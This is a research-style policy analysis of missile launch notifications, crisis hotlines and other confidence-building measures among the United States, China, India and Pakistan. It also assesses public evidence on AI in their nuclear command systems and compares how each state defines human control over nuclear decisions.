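In August the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches and to name the general class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the direction. The list of signatories that Norway's mission in Geneva published with the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) includes neither China nor India. China's ambassador called the statement political, criticised American notification practice and said that China's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it.

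The Hague Code of Conduct is a voluntary arrangement in which 145 countries tell one another about missile and space launches. China has never joined it. The code sets no 24-hour deadline, according to both the EU consortium and Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, though Rodgers and colleagues fault China for breaking one. Liang traces the 24-hour rule to the 1988 agreement and to a 2009 agreement between China and Russia. Because Chinese forces have already promised Russia a full day's warning, neither secrecy nor military procedure fully explains why they gave the Americans two hours.

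Even the short notices gave some warning, and they also helped China diplomatically. Rodgers and colleagues report that at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chinese diplomats cited the 2024 notice as evidence of transparency. But because China promised nothing, the United States has no agreed standard to point to and no regular meeting at which to complain.

### China and India

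China and India have never agreed where their Himalayan border runs, so they made rules for the soldiers along it. In 1993 they promised to respect the "line of actual control", the rough limit of the territory each side holds. A 1996 agreement banned gunfire within two kilometres of the line and required notice of larger exercises. A 2005 protocol set out what patrols should do when they met, and in 2013 the two governments agreed not to follow each other's patrols where the line is disputed. The 1996 agreement also required the two sides to exchange maps, but they completed the exchange only for the least contested stretch.

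On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones, clubs and iron rods. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. They were the first deaths in a clash on the line in 45 years. The agreements had failed at their main purpose, but the soldiers kept to their habit of not shooting, which probably kept the number of deaths down. That habit soon weakened. India gave its commanders more freedom to use firearms, and in September soldiers fired warning shots, for which each government blamed the other.

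Indian and Chinese army commanders kept talking throughout, unlike American and Chinese commanders in 2022. They met a week after the deaths, and over about twenty rounds of talks they pulled troops back and created buffer zones at several points. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on patrols in the last two disputed areas, and in August 2025 they set up an expert group on the boundary and more meetings between generals. Both armies needed to keep talking because they had thousands of men close to each other in the mountains.

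None of these mechanisms deals with nuclear forces. The Toda Peace Institute (2023) has published a call for nuclear dialogue among China, India and Pakistan, but China and India still have no official nuclear dialogue. No known agreement requires either country to tell the other about a missile test.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, yet they have more nuclear confidence-building measures with each other than either the United States or India has with China. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material. To make the agreement workable, they have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January since 1992. The lists are secret, and neither country inspects the other's sites. Each reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant in the first exchange, but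 the exchanges continued.

Since 2005, India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile flight tests under an agreement that also keeps launch sites and target areas away from the border. They give at least 72 hours' notice, according to the Arms Control Association.

The 2025 conflict put these agreements under strain. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir that April, India suspended a treaty on sharing river water and expelled Pakistan's military attachés, but it did not withdraw from the nuclear agreements. The fighting in May ended after the two armies' directors of military operations spoke over their hotline, and on 1 January 2026 the governments exchanged their lists of nuclear installations as usual. However, the ban on attacking these installations was narrow and did not prevent India's strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases.

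India and Pakistan have a military hotline, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan when an Indian air force unit launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake on 9 March 2022. The missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India admitted the launch only two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. India first blamed a technical malfunction. An inquiry then found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

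No agreement between India and Pakistan covered the launch. The 2005 agreement applies to planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice only of accidents involving nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because a single missile in a quiet month looked like a mistake. Its commanders might have judged the same missile differently in May 2025, when the two countries were fighting.

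Investigators needed months to establish the cause, but India could have told Pakistan within minutes that nobody had ordered the launch. A government whose software had just done something unexpected would also be tempted to wait until it understood what had happened.

### India and the United States

India and the United States have no known bilateral agreement like the ones above. They are partners and do not plan for nuclear war with each other, so they have had little reason to negotiate one. In 2015 they agreed to set up secure hotlines between their leaders and between their national security advisers. India also joined the Hague Code in June 2016 and, as The Wire reported at the time, became obliged to give notice of ballistic missile and space launches. The notices go to all members, including the United States.

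| Pair | Basis for notice of ballistic missile launches | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 1988 agreement | 24 hours |
| China and Russia | 2009 agreement | 24 hours |
| India and Pakistan | 2005 agreement | 72 hours |
| India and United States | Hague Code | No fixed minimum |
| United States and China | China decides case by case | None |
| China and India | No known agreement | None |

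China, India and the United States have each accepted a fixed deadline, but always with a country outside the group of three.

### Why some measures lasted

Most of the measures that survived a crisis had become routine. An officer sends a launch notice or hands over a list when it is due, and a senior official would have to decide to stop the practice. Meetings between defence officials are easier to stop because each one needs an invitation, a delegation and political approval. They also attract attention. American officials warned for more than a year that the lack of talks with China could lead to an accidental conflict, which showed Beijing how much Washington wanted the talks to resume. By contrast, Russia would gain little by withholding launch notices, and it would lose the American ones.

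A narrow subject also helps, because the parties can agree on it without resolving their other disputes. At the 1980 review in Moscow, for example, Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

But the US-China maritime talks were also narrow, technical and annual, and China cancelled them. Being narrow and routine therefore does not protect a measure unless both sides would lose something if it ended. Moscow and Washington each wanted to know about the other's launches, and India and Pakistan each want to protect their reactors from attack, but China saw less benefit in making American patrols safer.

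The fact that a measure has lasted also doesn't prove that it prevents war. Governments may keep the yearly list going partly because it requires almost nothing of them. The best evidence of an effect comes from the Incidents at Sea reviews, where each navy named a dangerous practice and the other changed it. The case for hotlines and launch notices depends on a few episodes and on the reasonable assumption that a warned officer is less likely to panic.

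### From ships to software

Most of these agreements cover actions the other side can see. A captain can photograph a ship that comes too close, and satellites detect missile launches, so a government that fails to give notice of one is caught at once. But when a state installs a new version of its early-warning software, the building and the radar look the same, even though the program may behave quite differently. A rival that suspected a broken promise would have no visible evidence to present at the annual review.

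It is also hard to say what a notice about software would announce, because military software may change every week and most changes are trivial, whereas a missile test has a date and a place. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks Cold War experience is somewhat useful for understanding the AI talks that Washington and Beijing began planning in 2026, but she too expects the technology to create new difficulties.

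Some older measures would apply to AI with little change. A hotline works as long as someone answers it, even if a software fault caused the emergency. Rules about distance and mock attacks can apply to uncrewed ships as well as crewed ones, because the other captain can judge a ship's actions without knowing who or what is steering. Launch notices may become more useful as AI spreads, because a notice received the day before a missile test gives the officer on duty an independent reason to doubt a program that mistakes the test for an attack.

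The lists of nuclear facilities that India and Pakistan exchange are the closest precedent for telling a rival where AI is in use, since each government accepts the other's list without inspections. However, India can compare Pakistan's list with its own satellite images because reactors are large and stay in place, whereas it would have to take a list of the programs in a command centre on trust.

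## How much is known about AI in the three states' nuclear forces?

None of the three governments has published a list of the AI programs in its nuclear forces. The nearest substitute is a survey by Lora Saalman that SIPRI published in February 2026. She drew on government documents, technical journals, company announcements and news reports. For each country, she examined the nuclear chain of command, the government's position on military AI, and the weapons and support systems that might use AI.

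She found that the United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, that China comes a distant second, and that Indian officials avoid the subject. She also sees increasing signs that China and the United States are putting AI into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. In her view, India's military AI has little to do with nuclear weapons so far but could have nuclear uses later.

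The survey brings together much scattered material, but its entries vary in quality. SIPRI selected the systems with "the strongest potential for AI integration" and acknowledges that its sources don't always reveal what the AI does. One entry may depend on a general's testimony to Congress, and another on the reasoning that AI would make a missile more accurate.

### Three grades of evidence

Each example below has one of three grades. "Officially confirmed" means a government, its armed forces or its laboratories have said they use AI for the purpose or are working on it. "Reported" means journalists, outside researchers or a manufacturer have said so. "Inferred" means someone has reasoned that AI would be useful there, but no one has reported that it is present. The grades classify claims by source, not accuracy, since officials can exaggerate and newspapers can be right.

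China's DF-26, a dual-capable intermediate-range missile, shows why the grade matters. In the survey's summary, SIPRI's list of AI functions includes precision guidance and manoeuvrability, which it says China "has integrated" in the DF-26. In the main text, Saalman writes only that AI pattern recognition "would" help the missile hit moving ships. An American planner who read only the summary would conclude that China has an AI-guided missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. A diplomat who asked Beijing about it might get a truthful denial and learn nothing. The claim is also less relevant to nuclear weapons than it looks, because Kristensen and Korda report that China appears to be fielding a separate, conventional version of the DF-26 for attacking ships.

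The systems also differ in how close they are to nuclear weapons. Many entries are ordinary drones, patrol craft or fighter aircraft, which SIPRI reasonably includes because they could watch, disrupt or attack an enemy's nuclear forces. But AI in a patrol drone is not evidence of AI in NC3.

### Who can order a nuclear strike

In China, the Central Military Commission has authority over nuclear weapons. According to a report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Commission to the launch units. Bypassing the joint commands that direct conventional campaigns would save time. The lower command posts are underground, on vehicles or in aircraft. Almost all of this information comes from foreign researchers. Chinese official documents set out principles, and a November 2025 white paper mentions "strategic early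 warning, command and control", but China has not publicly explained how the Commission would reach its decision.

India described its nuclear command arrangements in a short press release in January 2003. The Nuclear Command Authority has two parts. The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". The Executive Council, under the national security adviser, supplies information for the decision and carries out the Political Council's orders. A Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. The government also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, in case an attack killed the leaders, but did not reveal them.

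The American president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders advise, but the president does not need their agreement. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, endorsed this rule before his confirmation hearing in October 2025. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he also explained that a centre at Strategic Command oversees the whole NC3 network and sets its requirements, while the armed services buy and run the equipment. One Air Force command is responsible for 68 per cent of the nuclear command and control systems. SIPRI found nothing as detailed from Beijing or New Delhi.

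These structures suggest where decision-support software would have the most influence. In the United States, it would shape the advice that reaches one person, the president. In India, the most likely place is the Executive Council, which prepares the information for the politicians. The place is harder to guess in China because little is known about who briefs the Commission in a crisis.

### China: satellites, gliders and early warning

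| Example | Grade | Connection with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the missile early-warning system | Inferred | Direct |
| Recognising targets from several radars | Reported | Could serve missile warning or air defence |
| Analysing satellite images | Reported, including military purchases | Could help find an enemy's launchers |
| Predicting the path of a hypersonic weapon | Reported research | Could serve warning or missile defence |
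| Steering hypersonic gliders or the DF-26 | Inferred | Direct for the nuclear versions |
| Decision aids in the H-6N and H-20 bombers | Inferred | Direct |
| Research at the nuclear weapons laboratory | Officially confirmed | Design and materials, outside NC3 |
| Language models for war games and support work | Reported | None known |

China is building a network of satellites and radars to detect missile attacks, but no public source establishes that machine learning interprets their data. SIPRI writes that AI "would ostensibly" help Chinese forces sift the information. The nearest thing to evidence is a 2018 article in China Youth Daily, a state newspaper, which reported that the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation began work in 2015 on software that recognises targets by combining data from several radars. Such software would suit either missile warning or air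 defence. Kristensen and Korda describe the warning system as still under development in 2026, so its designers may not have chosen its software yet.

SIPRI also mentions a November 2020 military contract for an AI-based "early warning platform", but the platform was for cyber threats, not missiles.

The evidence on satellite images is stronger because it includes purchases. In 2020 Chinese space institutes and military units ordered software to analyse images and combine data from several sources aboard satellites, according to a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. Asia Times reported in April 2022 that AI on the commercial satellite Jilin-1 identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. In machine learning, precision normally means the share of flagged objects that the program identified correctly. If it flagged 100 objects as missile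 launchers, about five would be something else. Precision does not measure how many real launchers the program missed.

SIPRI also reports that one Chinese satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier in May 2022 and that another took images of a naval base in Virginia, which came to light in May 2024. For both claims it cites only the same Asia Times article, which appeared before either date. Either the dates or the reference must be wrong, so both examples need another source before anyone relies on them.

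Chinese image analysis may matter more for India's land-based missiles than for America's. American missiles are in silos at known locations, so China needs no software to find them. India's depend more on being hidden. SIPRI's list of Indian forces for January 2024 has five types of land-based nuclear missile, all mobile.

Hypersonic gliders are weapons that a rocket releases at great speed and that then manoeuvre towards the target. SIPRI expects China to use AI in them because they have to steer and evade interception, and it calls the DF-27, a missile that may carry a glider, a "prime candidate". By the end of its survey, SIPRI treats this expectation as fact and refers to "China's applications of AI" in gliders. The most specific report is that researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy developed AI that predicts where a hypersonic weapon will go, which would help to track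 or shoot one down rather than to steer it. Chinese scientists have also published work on guiding several hypersonic vehicles together, but a published method may never be used in a missile.

The claims about bombers have the same problem. The summary lists the H-20 among the systems into which China has integrated AI, but according to the main text, it and the older H-6N "may have some level of AI inclusion". Kristensen and Korda write that China's new strategic bomber is still in development.

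The clearest official connection between AI and Chinese nuclear weapons is in laboratory research. Scientists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, have published work that uses deep learning to simulate debris from very fast collisions. The academy's graduate school has also held a seminar on AI in materials science. This research could help with weapon design, but it also has civilian uses and has no part in warning or launch decisions.

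One naval example shows how several unconfirmed possibilities can look like a capability. In July 2020 the Chinese navy gave an ocean-mapping contract to StarTest Marine, a company that also sells a device called the GeoSide1400. SIPRI describes the device as an uncrewed underwater vehicle that could detect enemy submarines. In the title of the manual SIPRI cites, the manufacturer calls it a side-scan sonar, an instrument for making images of the seabed. SIPRI does not establish that the navy bought the device or that the device contains AI.

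Chinese military researchers have reportedly tested an experimental system with the commercial language models Ernie Bot and Spark to prepare it for unpredictable human opponents. The armed forces also use DeepSeek's models for non-combat support. No source in the survey connects any of these systems to nuclear command.

### India: factories, borders and doubtful missiles

| Example | Grade | Connection with nuclear weapons |
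|---|---|---|
| Designing and building Agni and Prithvi missiles | Reported by one website, quoting an official | Direct, but only in production |
| Fast image processing on Rafale fighters | Reported, but unclear for India's aircraft | Possible nuclear role |
| AI in Mirage 2000 fighters | Inferred | Documented nuclear role |
| Monitoring systems on new warships | Reported | May include nuclear vessels |
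| Border surveillance | Officially confirmed | Conventional |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft and underwater craft | Reported, mostly in development | Conventional |
| Computer chips and fusion research | Inferred | Remote |

Indian officials write about military AI mainly as a way to watch the borders and stop infiltrators, smugglers and terrorists. A July 2022 report by the Department of Defence Production covers command systems, surveillance, autonomous weapons and logistics but, according to SIPRI, does not contain the word "nuclear". In 2018 a defence task force included nuclear warfare among the fields where India might use AI, but gave no specifics.

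In the most direct Indian example, the director of the Defence Research and Development Laboratory, a government missile laboratory, reportedly said in February 2025 that it was using AI to streamline the production of Agni, Prithvi and Akash missiles. Such software can compare data on materials, aerodynamics and engines to predict a design's performance and find flaws before assembly. SIPRI's only source for the statement is a defence-news website. If the report is accurate, AI may make the missiles cheaper or more reliable, but this use would not affect whether India could mistake a false alarm for an attack.

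SIPRI adds that all three missile families carry nuclear warheads, which is doubtful for Akash. Akash is an air-defence missile, and SIPRI's own list of India's land-based nuclear missiles for January 2024 includes only Prithvi-II and Agni-I to Agni-IV. NTI's list also omits Akash. Both lists support the claim for Agni and Prithvi, so it is safest to accept it only for those two.

The survey also needs correcting on the Agni-V, which it classes as an intercontinental missile. Kristensen and Korda class it as intermediate-range in 2026. They also report that India has recently fielded it with the ability to carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. SIPRI does not think this multiple-warhead technology uses AI.

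It is harder to tell which of India's aircraft have a nuclear role. SIPRI treats the Rafale fighter as part of India's nuclear forces, while NTI writes only that India could convert its Rafales to such a role. SIPRI found almost no official information about a nuclear role for Indian aircraft in its 2024 account of the country's forces. The exception was the Mirage 2000H, which India modified for nuclear strikes in the 1990s, according to one detailed source.

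The Mirage has the better-documented nuclear role, but the evidence that it uses AI is weaker than for the Rafale. SIPRI infers that India's Mirages may contain some AI because France has modernised its own. For the Rafale, SIPRI cites a processor from the French company Thales that handles aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier equipment. But one of SIPRI's references is a November 2024 article about an upgrade, and India's first Rafales had all arrived by 2022. India may have bought the upgrade since, though SIPRI gives no evidence of it.

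The Indian navy is reportedly adding AI to the systems that monitor engines, electricity and damage aboard its next warships, including nuclear vessels, though "nuclear" may refer to a ship's reactor rather than its weapons. Indian companies and laboratories are also developing underwater drones. Larsen & Toubro, an engineering company, displayed three in 2020. One could operate for eight hours, which is long enough to inspect a harbour entrance but not to follow a missile submarine on a patrol lasting weeks. The Ghatak, a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft, is still in development and has no defined nuclear mission.

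Some of SIPRI's entries are only distantly related to weapons, and similar ones could be written for almost every industrial country. SIPRI includes India's investment in semiconductor factories because chips can run simulations of nuclear explosions, and its interest in fusion energy because fusion research can help weapons scientists.

### The United States: warheads, bombers and laboratories

| Example | Grade | Connection with nuclear weapons |
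|---|---|---|
| Designing, making and monitoring warheads | Officially confirmed | Direct, outside NC3 |
| OpenAI models at the national laboratories | Announced by the company | Research and weapons security |
| Drone inspections of B-52 bombers | Officially confirmed | Dual-capable aircraft |
| Predicting faults in F-35 fighters | Reported by the contractor | Some F-35s can carry nuclear bombs |
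| Warning analysis, planning and decision support at Strategic Command | Officially confirmed as an aim; current use unclear | Direct |
| AI in NC3 receivers, terminals and voice links | Official statement of potential; use inferred | Direct |
| AI pilots in test aircraft | Officially confirmed | Conventional |

The best-supported American use of AI is in maintaining the warheads themselves. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for them, released an AI strategy in March 2024 that covers the search for new materials, faster simulations of designs, manufacturing, and the monitoring of weapons as they age. In manufacturing, for example, engineers can compare measurements of a finished part with a simulation to help certify that the part will work. The Department of Energy has also stated that AI already assists this work.

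OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would supply its models to the US national laboratories for up to 15,000 scientists to use, and install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The company described the nuclear weapons part of the project as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing weapons and materials. The announcement confirms that a commercial AI company works with the weapons laboratories, but does not indicate that a language model is used in warning or launch procedures.

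Maintenance is the other well-documented area. Air Force units have used drones to inspect the surface of B-52 bombers, which is faster and safer than sending people up. The F-35 programme chose the company C3 AI to predict when aircraft will need repairs. In 2023 the Air Force announced plans to fit B-52s with pods that can hold AI-driven sensors. SIPRI infers that the B-2, another nuclear bomber, probably has similar AI because it needs similar abilities. SIPRI's account also includes a communications unit for the B-52 that combines a mobile phone network, cloud storage and a satellite link, none of which requires AI.

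SIPRI found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident missile, which American submarines carry. It also found that the Minuteman III, the only American land-based nuclear missile, has sophisticated navigation but does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

The evidence is weaker for systems closer to the president. According to SIPRI, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential uses of AI in very-low-frequency radio receivers, terminals for bomber crews and the voice conferences that connect the president with other leaders. The list is from an undated web page and does not show that AI is already in use. The AI's task also matters, because removing noise from a voice line would not change the president's decision, while summarising the advisers' arguments could.

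AI has piloted military aircraft in tests, but these did not involve nuclear missions. In May 2024 the US Air Force secretary rode in a modified F-16 while AI flew it in a mock dogfight, coming within 1,000 feet of a human-piloted fighter. AI has also flown a combat drone in formation with an F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. SIPRI suggests that such drones might one day take part in nuclear missions.

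### What Strategic Command's leaders have said

General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command, argued in October 2024 that AI could help the command make faster and better decisions, provided that a human decision remained part of the process, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In March 2025, he told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and needed data scientists to do so. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). That wording suggests that the command wanted AI in its nuclear systems but had not adopted it widely.

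In written answers that autumn, Correll responded to eleven questions about NC3 without mentioning AI, although he promised to explore "all possible technologies". He did mention AI in an answer about electronic warfare, describing a plan for "AI-ready" software to help map radio and radar activity. The term presumably means that the command could add AI later.

Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll, speaking at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, described the Pentagon as modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time. In Salem's account, he did not say that the AI was going into NC3.

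In August Correll spoke at a military intelligence conference in Tampa, Florida. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI could detect signs of change long before a human analyst and so give leaders more warning. He also described software that would support decisions and quickly model possible missions, but said AI would not replace people for key decisions. He thought the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, for tasks including command and control, would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He conceded that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology, because programs often fail to mature and agencies keep their data apart.

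Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that in the same speech, Correll warned that rival states were experimenting with deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns, and said that controlling information might become as important as controlling territory.

These statements are good evidence of what the command wants, and they officially confirm that the United States aims to use AI for warning analysis and decision support. They are weaker evidence of what is in service, because commanders who describe a promising technology are often also asking for money, staff or help from industry. Neither man named a program that officers now use to assess a nuclear attack.

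### Is AI already inside NC3?

Two informed accounts appear to disagree about AI's role in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But he considered indirect integration, through adjacent intelligence and conventional systems, "all but certain". Kristensen and Korda wrote in 2026 that AI clearly contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems.

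The word "directly" probably explains much of the difference. A program that predicts when a radio transmitter will fail helps operate NC3 but takes no part in decisions, so Kristensen and Korda could count it while Shanahan could leave it out. Cotton's testimony is harder to reconcile with Shanahan's statement, because adopting AI into the "nuclear systems architecture" sounds fairly direct. Shanahan quoted another part of that testimony, about AI remaining subordinate to human authority.

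Kristensen and Korda published after the survey, but their work is also only partly independent of it. They cite a 2023 study by CNA, an American research organisation, for their claim about NC3, but they cite SIPRI's survey for the assumption that AI mainly does support work. The two publications therefore agree partly because one relies on the other. Kristensen and Korda's accounts of the missiles and bombers are a better check on the survey because they come from separate research on nuclear forces, and they correct it on several points.

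### Unequal openness

The United States publishes more than China or India at every level. Air Force doctrine from August 2025 identifies the equipment in the service's part of NC3, and senators question commanders in public. A paper published by an American laboratory discusses how AI and better sensors might expose US missile submarines and suggests mobile land-based missiles as a possible remedy. China publishes general policy and a good deal of technical research, but few details of its command system. India's main public document on nuclear command is more than twenty years old, and the government has published almost nothing that connects AI with nuclear weapons.

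Counting the survey's entries would therefore be a poor way to compare the three forces. A long American list partly reflects how much the United States publishes, and a short Indian list might mean either that India has little AI in its nuclear forces or that it discloses little about what it has.

Chinese journals don't fully make up for official silence. Many of the articles Saalman reviewed analyse American weapons and research, so they are better evidence of what Chinese experts believe about the United States than of what China has built. On India, SIPRI describes a "concerted refusal" by Indian envoys to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, but the interviews it cites date from 2018 and may not reflect what Indian officials would say now.

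SIPRI argues that technical, media and industry reports cover the three countries more evenly and so are a better starting point for talks. Such reports exist for all three countries, but their quality differs. Many of the reports on the United States come from the armed forces' news pages. Much of the evidence on China comes from American researchers and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, and several of the reports on India come from defence-news websites. Manufacturers in all three countries also have a reason to describe ordinary automation as AI.

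The difference between the countries could also shrink because states disclose less. Kristensen and Korda find that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. The United States has not formally withdrawn its 2022 policy on AI, but without a new posture review it is unclear whether the policy still applies. SIPRI reports that in India, much online coverage of AI meetings that once drew lessons from nuclear disarmament has disappeared.

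### What open sources cannot settle

Public evidence does not show whether any of the three states now uses machine learning to help decide if a missile warning is real, which is the use most closely connected with accidental war. China and India have made no official statement either way. The United States has stated an intent to use it but has not named a system.

Purchase contracts are similarly incomplete evidence. A contract proves that a military unit wanted a product, but the product may have failed its tests, or officers may have ignored it. Much of the Chinese contract evidence dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, so China may have since replaced that software with something far more capable.

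Outsiders also cannot trace how information moves between conventional and nuclear headquarters. Public evidence makes it plausible that the Chinese armed forces use AI to find ships in satellite images. If they do, and the same images reach the officers who brief the Central Military Commission, AI already influences nuclear decisions, even though nobody has installed it in NC3. AI used in American intelligence reports or Indian border cameras could have the same effect.

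## Do the three states mean the same thing by human control?

Chinese, Indian and American officials all say that people must stay in charge when armed forces use AI, but their promises cover different things. The United States has promised human involvement in actions that inform or carry out a president's nuclear decision. China has promised human control of "relevant weapon systems", a phrase it has not defined. In talks about conventional weapons, India has called for human judgement and oversight, but it has made no known commitment about AI in its nuclear forces. A government could therefore keep its promise even if software produced the warning that led it to launch.

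### The American wording

American officials often describe human involvement in terms of a loop. With a human "in the loop", a system waits for a person to approve its action. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without either check.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers sending the order and firing the weapon, and "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. The review went further than a national commission on AI, which had recommended the year before that the government affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. But the promise covers only "critical" actions, and it leaves the Pentagon to decide which actions qualify.

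General Cotton repeated the review's sentence almost word for word to Congress in March 2025, two months into the second Trump administration, in the latest full restatement in SIPRI's survey. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 that would deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". That wording covers the launch but not the warning before it.

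Admiral Correll said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted him in a July speech, which the association published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The quoted remark does not identify the data. If the data include missile warnings, the 2022 promise would require a person at that step, but it does not specify how much that person has to check.

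The Pentagon uses different language for conventional weapons. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons since January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, who helped draft it as a Pentagon official, says the directive avoids the word "loop" because it falsely implies that someone supervises a weapon from launch to impact. A State Department advisory board raised the same objection to "human control" in October 2023 and urged the government to resist the term. An aircraft's crew can decide whether to release a guided bomb, for example, but the bomb steers itself after release.

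### China's "relevant weapon systems"

In a December 2021 position paper at the United Nations, China wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that states should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. China did not specify which systems it meant, so the phrase could cover nuclear missiles, armed drones or every weapon that contains AI. China became more specific in November 2024, when its leader and the American president jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

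A year later, China's white paper on arms control returned to the general wording. Its official English translation introduced the term "human primacy". The paper called on states to "ensure that human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and to keep all relevant weapons systems under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

Responsibility differs from control, because a leader can be fully responsible for a launch ordered after software has supplied a false picture of an attack. The aim of preventing unauthorised actions is also narrow. It covers a machine that fires by itself or an officer who fires without permission, but not a misled leader who gives a proper order, since that launch is authorised.

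SIPRI treats the change of wording as a sign that China's position may be shifting. That is possible, but the white paper discussed military AI in general, and China has not publicly withdrawn the 2024 statement. Still, a white paper on arms control would have been an obvious place to repeat the nuclear wording. SIPRI notes that China's definition of human control remains unclear to outsiders, and neither document clarifies it.

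### India's judgement and oversight

India's most detailed statement comes from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In May 2025, India argued there that human judgement and oversight are essential when armed forces use such weapons. It defined full autonomy as a human being out of the loop "in the cumulative execution of critical functions", which it listed as identifying, selecting and engaging a target. "Cumulative" seems to mean that a weapon is fully autonomous only if it does all three without a person. On that reading, a drone that finds several possible targets, waits for an operator to choose one and then attacks it by itself would not be fully autonomous.

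India also wanted any international framework to exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. The weapons exclusion is large, because a weapon with a human on the loop can fire unless somebody stops it. SIPRI found that Indian official papers on military AI deal mainly with uncrewed systems, so excluding uncrewed vehicles would exempt the equipment that India discusses most.

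The nearest Indian equivalent on nuclear weapons is the 2003 press release that gives the Political Council sole power to authorise their use. It is clear about who decides, but it predates today's AI by many years and sets no limits on software that helps the Executive Council prepare information for the politicians.

The shared vocabulary can mislead, because no term has the same use in all three countries. The United States and China both speak of "human control" over nuclear decisions, and the United States and India both speak of "human judgement" over conventional weapons.

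### One warning, six texts

Suppose software in a warning centre rates an alert as 97 per cent likely to be a real attack. An officer passes it on, and a leader orders a launch. In a second version, the software sends the alert straight to the leader, and everything else stays the same. The table applies the main texts to both versions.

| Text | An officer passes on the alert | The software alerts the leader directly |
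|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Satisfied, if passing on an alert counts as being "in the loop" | Probably broken |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| China's position paper, 2021 | Open: may not cover warning software | Open |
| China's white paper, 2025 | Satisfied on responsibility, open on control | The same |
| India's press release, 2003 | Satisfied, if the Political Council gives the order | The same |
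| India's statement on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Only the American review clearly distinguishes the two versions, because only it mentions the information that reaches the leader. But it does not require that the officer see the original sensor data, have time to study them or be free to hold the alert back. An officer who automatically forwards every alert above 95 per cent would satisfy it, and so would Petrov, who doubted his screen.

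The Chinese texts are harder to apply to a warning program because it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. China has promised to keep the program under human control only if "weapon systems" includes the sensors and command links that serve a missile, as well as the missile and its launcher. The 2021 wording about suspending a system at any time is also hard to apply, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. China presumably meant that people should be able to stop a system before it fires.

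In India, by contrast, a council authorises nuclear use. Several people might question an alert that one person would accept, but they are a weaker safeguard if they all rely on the same figure from the same program.

If the 97 per cent figure is accurate, about three in every hundred such alerts are false. A leader who launched on one of those three could still comply with every text that applies to the first version, although China's wording is uncertain. The texts mostly specify who makes the decision, and none sets a standard for the evidence behind it.

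### When a missile could be either kind

American policy requires human control for nuclear weapons and human judgement for conventional ones. This distinction is hard to apply to dual-capable systems. Suppose the US Air Force uses an AI planning tool for a fighter that can carry either kind of bomb. The aircraft comes under Directive 3000.09 when it carries conventional bombs and under the posture review when it carries a nuclear one. A Chinese radar operator watching the aircraft would not know which rule applies, though the crew would.

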